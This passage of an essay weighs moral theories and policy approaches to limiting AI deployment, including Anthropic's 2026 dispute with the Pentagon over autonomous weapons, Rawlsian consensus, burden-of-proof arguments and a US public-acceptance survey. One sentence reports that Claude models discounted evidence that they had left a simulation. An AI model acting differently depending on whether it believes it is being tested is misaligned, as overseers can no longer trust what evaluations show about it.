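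When theories have no common unit, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord would rescale them to have equal influence by equalising their variance, a measure of how widely a theory's scores for different options are spread. If the minister did this using only her two options, the gap between deploying and not deploying would be the same size on both theories. She would then follow the more probable theory and deploy the weapon, even if doing so were an atrocity according to the deontological theory.

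Absolute constraints cause more trouble. In one of their examples, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is 99 per cent sure that utilitarianism is true, but has 1 per cent credence in a theory on which lying is always wrong, whatever the stakes. If he treats lying as infinitely bad on that theory, his 1 per cent credence outweighs everything else and he must let the ten people die. By the same reasoning, a minister with 1 per cent credence in an absolute ban on killing by machine could never deploy the weapon. But she probably also has some credence in an absolute duty to protect her citizens, and the calculation has no answer when there are infinities on both sides.

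MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord point out that the same problem arises without any moral uncertainty, as in Pascal's argument for believing in God. They also suggest that an absolutist theory may only rank options, without measuring how much better one is than another, or that Doug could compare his theories differently. If lying is equally bad on both theories, saving a life becomes infinitely important on the utilitarian theory. Even about 0.01 per cent credence in that theory would then be enough to make lying the better choice. They admit that this comparison seems less natural than the first. The example makes it hard to see the method as neutral, because its result depends heavily on a comparison that neither theory provides.

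The method can still reveal the assumptions behind a decision. If the minister refuses to save the 40 lives while giving deontology only 40 per cent credence, she must think that the wrong outweighs more than 100 lives, and her colleagues can ask her why.

### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic combined several reasons when it limited military use of Claude. The company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. By early 2026 the two were disputing whether Claude could ever operate fully autonomous weapons or carry out mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted contracts that allowed "any lawful use", and American policy does not ban autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to back down, according to ASIS International's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*.

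Amodei (2026) refused the Pentagon's demand the day before the deadline, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that the Pentagon had threatened to drop Claude, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its safeguards. He thought the last two threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential. The German broadcaster DW (2026) also reported the threat to use Cold War-era legislation.

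Hegseth then announced that he was ordering the designation. Anthropic challenged it in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026) by a vote of two to one (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider Claude's continued use in its systems a national-security risk. The ruling concerns the government's power to exclude a supplier and does not settle whether Claude is fit to choose targets.

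Anthropic gave different kinds of reason for its two limits in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*. It objected to autonomous weapons because current models are not reliable enough and would endanger American soldiers and civilians. It objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle, because it considers such surveillance a violation of fundamental rights.

Some of Amodei's language about weapons sounds more like principle. He wrote that the company could not accept the Pentagon's request "in good conscience", and that without proper oversight the weapons could not be relied on to exercise the "critical judgment" of trained troops. A deontologist could also see his refusal to supply a dangerous product as fulfilling a duty not to take part in wrongful harm. But he also wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and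 he offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable. He did not object in either statement that the weapons would wrong the enemy soldiers they selected. Someone who thought that machines should never choose whom to kill would be unlikely to offer to improve such weapons.

If the reason for the limit is reliability, better evidence should lift it. Anthropic has not said how reliable a model would have to be. If the standard were no more than one wrongful attack in 10,000 engagements, testers would need about 30,000 realistic engagements without a wrongful attack to be 95 per cent confident that a model met it, by the formula Kalra and Paddock used for cars. Much of that evidence could become outdated if the model were updated or an enemy learned to fool it. Amodei also asked for oversight and guardrails that he said did not yet exist, so accuracy alone would not be enough. His caution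 looks reasonable given the incidents later in the year in which Claude models discounted evidence that they had left a simulation.

The Pentagon could reply that its directive already requires realistic tests, and that it can judge a weapon better than a software company can. This is a serious reply to an objection about reliability, but it would be stronger if the deputy secretary could not waive the review for urgent military need. An independent test that both sides accepted could settle much of the dispute. A consequentialist might also lift the limit early in an emergency, if losing a war would be worse than using a weapon that makes more mistakes than soldiers do.

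None of this would satisfy someone who opposes the weapons on grounds of dignity. That person would keep the limit until a human makes the decision to attack, however accurate Claude becomes. The confluence model would also keep the limit for weapons that kill people, but it would let Claude run a rocket interceptor alone, which Anthropic's wording seems to rule out. For surveillance, greater accuracy would strengthen the objection, because a more capable model could assemble a fuller picture of each person's life. People who supported Anthropic because they think no machine should choose whom to kill may therefore lose the company's support once the models are reliable enough.

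## Should such limits rest on moral theory at all?

In 2026, Anthropic's supporters could agree that Claude should not choose targets while disagreeing about why, because it was not yet reliable enough to satisfy any of them. Some philosophers and lawyers think most limits should work this way, with officials agreeing on a sensible rule, writing it into law and leaving the choice between consequentialism and deontology to philosophers.

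### What a theory adds to a rule

Suppose a city bans driverless taxis from the streets beside schools when children arrive and leave. A company then asks to run 20-kilogram delivery robots there at walking pace. If councillors made the rule because a taxi could kill a child, they can probably allow the robots. If they made it because the taxi company was testing its software around children without their parents' permission, they may have the same objection to the robots.

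The council can also use the reason for the rule to decide when to lift it, as Anthropic can with its limits on Claude. Knowing the reason also makes self-serving exceptions easier to spot. If the council exempts its own driverless street sweepers, which are heavier than the taxis, any parent can ask why the sweepers are less dangerous.

These are good arguments for basing limits on a reason, but that reason need not be a full moral theory. "Don't endanger children for the sake of a slightly cleaner street" is reason enough to limit the sweepers, and consequentialists and deontologists can both accept it. A theory is harder to avoid when reasons conflict. If the ban leads more parents to drive their children to school, and those parents crash more often than the taxis do, the council has to decide whether fewer injuries would justify a risk that some parents have refused. Any answer implicitly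 commits the council to part of a moral theory.

Some limits can rest on prudence instead of moral theory. D'Alessandro points out that we have self-interested reasons to protect humanity's future even if there are no objective moral truths, because extinction would ruin everyone's plans. This is a firm basis for restricting a model that might kill everyone, including its makers. But prudence gives little protection to people whose deaths would not harm the deployer. An army that uses an unreliable weapon far from home may never suffer for killing villagers there, so an objection on their behalf has to be moral.

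### Whose theory?

Officials who want a theory cannot simply borrow the one that philosophers accept, because there isn't one. In 2020, David Bourget and David Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, to take the PhilPapers Survey, and 1,785 completed it. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report these answers to the question about moral theories:

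| View | Accept it or lean towards it | Chose only this view |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| Deontology | 32.1% | 19.7% |
| Consequentialism | 30.6% | 21.4% |
| Other | 18.2% | |

The percentages in the middle column add up to more than 100 because respondents could endorse several views. The most popular answer was virtue ethics, which starts from good character and has played only a small part in debates about deployment. The response rate was 23 per cent, so the figures may not represent the whole profession, but they leave little doubt that the profession is divided.

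The same philosophers agreed more about cases than about theories. In the trolley case, 63 per cent thought one ought to turn the trolley and 13 per cent thought one ought not to. In the footbridge case, 56 per cent opposed pushing the man and 22 per cent favoured it. They therefore disagree less about what to do than their theories suggest, though more than a fifth gave some other answer to each question.

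Even a proven theory might not be a legitimate basis for law. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, draws on John Rawls, who thought that reasonable people will always disagree about how to live, and that evidence and argument cannot be expected to lead them all to one view. Building a single doctrine into powerful AI would then impose it on people who reject it, which Gabriel warns could become a form of domination. He is writing about the values that AI systems should follow, but a licensing office that enforced one theory would face a similar objection. Weighing several theories by their probability would not answer the objection, because people may reasonably assign different probabilities.

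Rawls's solution was an "overlapping consensus", in which people accept the same principles for a limited subject, each for their own reasons. Gabriel considers human rights as a basis for one. Some people support them because they think life is sacred, some because they believe in a contract between citizen and state, and others because rights have tended to make life better. But the most widely accepted rights, such as protection from violence, do not settle how a city should divide a small risk among its residents. Rights to goods such as healthcare would offer more guidance, though fewer people accept them.

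Gabriel also looked at a 2019 review of 84 documents on AI ethics. The review found that the documents were converging on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but that their writers disagreed about what these principles required. Companies had written many of the documents, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America had little part in them. Gabriel concluded that it might be too early to talk of a consensus on AI.

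Another of his proposals applies Rawls's idea of people choosing rules without knowing who they will be. He expects them to insist on safety and, he suggests more tentatively, on opportunities for human control and benefits for the worst-off. This helps with some cases, but the people choosing could still disagree about how much safety to give up for how much benefit.

All of these approaches rely on moral theory. The principle that we should not impose contested values on free and equal people is itself a moral claim, and a consequentialist might reject it if imposing the best policy would save enough lives. Rawls and Gabriel replace a theory of right acts with a theory of fair decisions, which is an advantage because people often accept a decision they opposed if they think it was made fairly. But declining to regulate isn't neutral. If the city lets the taxis in because its residents cannot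 agree on a theory, pedestrians who object still have to cross the road in front of them.

### Agreeing on the rule and not the reason

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people can often skip the search for shared principles. He says that judges and citizens in well-functioning legal systems rely on "incompletely theorized agreements", in which they accept a result and a modest explanation for it but no general theory. One person may want to protect an endangered species out of duty to nature, another because it keeps an ecosystem stable, and a third because it may yield a medicine, yet all three can support the same law. Likewise, drivers can accept a 60-mile-an-hour speed limit without having any theory of punishment.

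Sunstein is mainly interested in people who agree about particulars but disagree about abstract principles, the reverse of Rawls's main interest. He gives practical reasons for preferring this kind of agreement. Courts have many cases and little time, and their members have to go on working together. They also show each other respect by not attacking one another's deepest beliefs when a case does not require it. Sunstein quotes Stephen Breyer, who helped write the American federal sentencing guidelines, on why the drafters relied on past practice. Breyer said they couldn't work out a rational ranking of crimes because there were good arguments on opposing sides.

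In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) argue that people can agree on AI policies without settling their deeper disagreements. They think such agreements are most useful when a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a decision is urgent, and they give military AI as one example. The UN weapons talks fit this description well. Delegates who fear mistakes, arms races or affronts to dignity can support the same treaty, but a treaty would be unlikely if they had to agree on moral philosophy first.

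These agreements run into trouble when circumstances change. Stix and Maas admit that they may be brittle, because nobody has worked out how far they extend. For example, a treaty might forbid machines to select people to kill, and someone might then invent a police drone that picks people out of a crowd and fires stun darts at them. Governments that supported the treaty because software makes fatal mistakes may accept the drone, since its mistakes would rarely be fatal. Governments that think a machine should never choose whom to attack will want to extend the ban.

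Sunstein replies that lawyers can handle new cases by analogy without needing a deep theory. They would ask whether the drone is more like an autonomous gun or a speed camera. This often works, but the drone resembles both, since it picks its own target like the gun and its mistakes are usually survivable like the camera's. To decide which similarity matters, lawyers have to consider the reason for the treaty, which its supporters had agreed not to discuss.

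Stix and Maas also worry that a quick agreement on one policy could end a discussion that would have led to a better one, and they regard such agreements as stopgaps. But such agreements may last longer than that suggests. The speed limit has lasted for generations without a shared theory, because new cars raise much the same questions as old ones. Agreement without theory is more fragile for autonomous systems because their abilities change faster than those of cars.

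### From principles to practice

Agreement on an abstract principle can achieve very little. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argues that general principles work in medicine because doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe their patients a legal duty of loyalty. They also have long-established professional standards, committees that apply those standards to hard cases, and boards that can end a doctor's career. AI developers had almost none of this when he was writing. He cites a study in which a leading computing association's code of ethics had little effect on software engineers' decisions.

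Mittelstadt also argues that words such as "fairness" and "dignity" hide real conflicts. Suppose the taxi company improves its cameras, so that a wheelchair user's yearly risk of death on the road falls from 20 in a million to 18, while everyone else's falls to 14. The taxis are fair in that they make nobody less safe, but unfair in that they leave some people in more danger than others. A council that has promised only to be fair has not yet decided which kind of fairness it requires. He says each step from the principle to a detailed requirement needs its own justification, which wide agreement on the principle does not supply.

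Mittelstadt is right to criticise lists of vague principles, and the European AI Act, with its detailed bans and duties, is closer to what he wanted. But his argument counts against vague principles more than against moral theory. In the wheelchair case, most consequentialists would license the taxis because they save lives. A contractualist who compares risks would probably agree, because the wheelchair users are also safer than before, unless the company could easily make their risk equal to everyone else's. Both theories give a clearer answer than the word "fair" does. Mittelstadt's remedies include licences for developers of high-risk AI, independent audits and the study of real cases. These are good ways to apply moral reasons, but someone still has to decide what the auditors should look for.

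Another way to avoid the argument over moral theory is to rely on existing law. The philosopher Maciej Zając makes this case for weapons in *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* (2024). He argues that the laws of war are already a compromise between military need and concern for humanity, so people who want to tighten them for humanity's sake, or relax them because of military need, are usually counting the same consideration twice.

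This is a fair warning, but governments have sometimes had good reason to revise the compromise. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, although the law already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. The people who wrote the older rules could not have considered every later weapon. Gabriel mentions a similar point by the philosopher Henry Shue, who thought human rights protect people against the standard threats of their time. If a new technology creates a new standard threat, people may need protection they did not need before.

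Engineering standards also contain moral judgements. Regulators of large airliners, for example, expect designs to keep the rate of a catastrophic system failure to about one in a billion flight hours or less. Engineers can work out whether a design meets that figure, but they cannot derive the figure itself from physics, because it depends on how much safety is worth paying for and who bears the risk. Regulators can apply an existing standard without revisiting these judgements, and usually should, but they have to consider them when they set the first standard for a new kind of machine.

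### Do principles for people carry over to machines?

Most moral theorists assume that the same basic principles apply everywhere, so that whether you may use force against an attacker depends on the same considerations at home and in a war. Linda Eggert doubts that this holds for machines. She has already argued that a terrified soldier's excuse and a driver's freedom to put herself first do not carry over to the machines that replace them. She adds that a driverless car should try to minimise harm to everyone, while an autonomous weapon should attack only people who have lost their protection against attack, for instance by posing an unjust threat. She uses the term "double divergence" for her view that the principles for machines differ from those for people and also differ between cars and weapons.

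Her examples do not clearly show that the basic principles differ. A soldier who shoots a harmless man in terror has still done something wrong, even if we excuse him or blame him less. If a weapon should never do the same, the rule about what is permissible has not changed. The difference between cars and weapons also has a simpler explanation, which is that one principle applies to both. We should not harm people who have done nothing to lose their protection, so a car may not aim at anyone, but a weapon may aim at some enemy soldiers. Human drivers and soldiers already follow different rules for the same reason.

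The driver's freedom to favour herself is harder to explain away. She may refuse to swerve into a wall to save five strangers, but it is unclear whether she may buy a car programmed not to swerve, or whether the manufacturer or the state should decide. Yet this is a question about what people may do with machines, and answering it takes more moral theory. The same is true of Eggert's suggestion that handing a harmful decision to a machine might be a category of its own, between doing harm and allowing it. If she is right, deontologists will have to work out how strong the reasons against it are. She presents her paper as setting out such questions, not as arguing for giving up on theory.

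Her argument does rule out letting a machine do a job just because it passes the test we set for people. An 18-year-old can get a driving licence after less than an hour with an examiner, partly because the examiner can assume the applicant knows that a child may follow a ball into the road, which nobody can assume about software. However strange the machine is, people still decide whether to deploy it, and existing moral theories were made for people.

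### Who has to prove what?

When neither side can convince the other, the outcome may depend on who bears the burden of proof. Zając thinks the dispute over autonomous weapons has reached this stage. He writes that no major participant has changed their mind after a decade of talks, and that armies will either acquire the weapons or not, whatever philosophers conclude, so he divides the burden of proof.

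Defenders of autonomous weapons have to show that the weapons can comply with the laws of war. Showing this for a particular design requires rigorous tests in realistic conditions, and Zając expects many designs, especially those based on machine learning, to fail. But one plausible example is enough to refute the claim that no such weapon could ever comply. Zając's example is an unmanned fighter that attacks only enemy aircraft in airspace closed to civilian traffic. There are no bystanders there, and in long-range combat the enemy crews can surrender only by bailing out.

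People who want a ban for any other reason have to prove their case. Zając gives roughly this argument:

1. Governments have a duty to protect their citizens' basic rights, and they need military strength to do so.
2. Autonomous weapons would probably provide a large military advantage.
3. So a ban would ask countries under threat, such as Ukraine, Taiwan and South Korea, to accept a serious risk.
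4. Whoever asks others to accept a serious risk must give reasons that are equally weighty and that everyone accepts.

He thinks the existing objections do not meet this standard. The danger to nuclear deterrence comes closest, but it counts only against certain weapons. A ban would not stop terrorists or dictators, who already break the law. He finds the deontological objections weaker still, especially the claim that killing by machine is arbitrary, since a lawful attack targets soldiers because they are soldiers. He also thinks an army that obeys the laws of war already respects enemy soldiers' dignity as much as it can while they are trying to kill its people.

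Zając acknowledges that his presumption in favour of the weapons is itself a moral claim. It rests on a government's duty to its citizens, and he attaches moral value to military strength only when it belongs to a government that respects human rights. A treaty would also bind governments that do not respect those rights. If two rivals both follow the presumption, both sets of citizens may end up less safe, as in the earlier example of an arms race. A government could then protect its people better by seeking a ban that its rival would also obey.

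The demand for reasons that everyone accepts is also too strict. Campaigners against slavery could not have met it in 1780. It would count against Zając's own position too, since many governments do not accept that obeying the present laws of war is all we owe to enemy soldiers. He is more convincing when he asks critics to apply the same tests to other weapons, because they would then have to say what they think of mines and artillery.

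A little arithmetic shows how much the burden of proof depends on values. Let *p* be the probability that a weapon would do more harm than good, *L* the loss from permitting it if it would, and *B* the loss from banning it if it would not. A consequentialist permits the weapon if

*p* × *L* < (1 − *p*) × *B*, which means *p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*)

If wrongly permitting an autonomous weapon would be as bad as wrongly forbidding it, a decision-maker should permit it whenever it is more likely than not to be beneficial. If wrongly permitting it would be nine times as bad, she needs to be more than 90 per cent confident that it is beneficial. A government that expects an invasion will think that wrongly forbidding the weapon would do great harm, and someone who fears that the weapon could set off a nuclear war will think the same of wrongly permitting it. Until they agree on how bad each mistake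 would be, they cannot agree on who has to prove what.

Deontologists may assign the burden of proof according to who would expose whom to harm. This is one reason why a presumption in favour of deploying military systems does not extend to civilian products. A taxi company has no duty to defend a nation, and the pedestrians it endangers are not attacking anyone. Drug regulators require manufacturers to show that a medicine is safe, and Häggström wants developers of powerful AI to meet the same requirement. But patients who die waiting for a medicine also have a claim, so even this familiar rule needs a defence.

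### What 589 Americans find acceptable

Officials could also set moral theory aside and ask the public. *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 589 Americans, chosen to match the population in sex, age and political affiliation, on 100 uses and treatments of AI. Each person judged 12 of them, first marking whether each was risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability, and then rating how acceptable it was from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

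| Use of AI | Average rating | Called it risky | Said it reduces accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding who is eligible for government benefits | 3.59 | 49% | 60% |
| Driving a car with no human on board | 3.43 | 94% | 38% |
| Performing surgery with no doctor present | 1.90 | 96% | 49% |
| Sentencing criminals without human review | 1.85 | 91% | 62% |
| Deciding whether to launch conventional bombs or missiles | 1.34 | 97% | 64% |

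When the researchers predicted each item's average rating using a formula fitted to the other 99, the five qualities accounted for 91.4 per cent of the variance in those ratings. Risk and benefit alone accounted for 69.6 per cent. Reduced accountability clearly mattered for what organisations do with AI, but not for what people do with it in their own lives.

The 91.4 per cent figure probably overstates how far these qualities explain people's judgements, because someone who dislikes a use of AI may tick every bad quality on the list. To allow for this, Eriksson and colleagues averaged the views of people who found each item acceptable and people who did not, and the qualities then accounted for 46.6 per cent. The formula also predicts average judgements, while individual judgements varied much more, and only about 70 people rated each item.

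The study is good evidence that many Americans care about more than harm and benefit, so a regulator who defends driverless taxis only with crash statistics may not persuade them. Surveys can also show whether people would consent to a risk, and whether they share the kind of convention that Robert Sparrow's argument about disrespect depends on.

Opinion surveys cannot show that a use of AI is permissible. In 1958, only 4 per cent of Americans told Gallup that they approved of marriage between black and white people, but that did not make the marriages wrong. Seeing a use of AI as "unnatural" was one of the strongest predictors of disapproval, but people have called many medical treatments unnatural and later welcomed them. The people surveyed about AI were all American, while those most likely to die in an attack by American missiles live elsewhere.

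Public judgement can rest on factual mistakes as well. Nearly as many people called the driverless car risky as called the missiles risky, although Waymo's taxis injure people far less often than human drivers do. Few respondents had any experience of such cars. Respondents with more experience of AI were somewhat more accepting of it, perhaps because using it reassured them or because people who already approve of AI use it more.

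A city council should therefore not treat a rating of 3.43 as final. It could publish the crash record, let residents try the taxis, and then ask them again. If some still objected because nobody had asked their permission, or because nobody would be held responsible for a death, the council would owe them a reply, even if they were a small minority.
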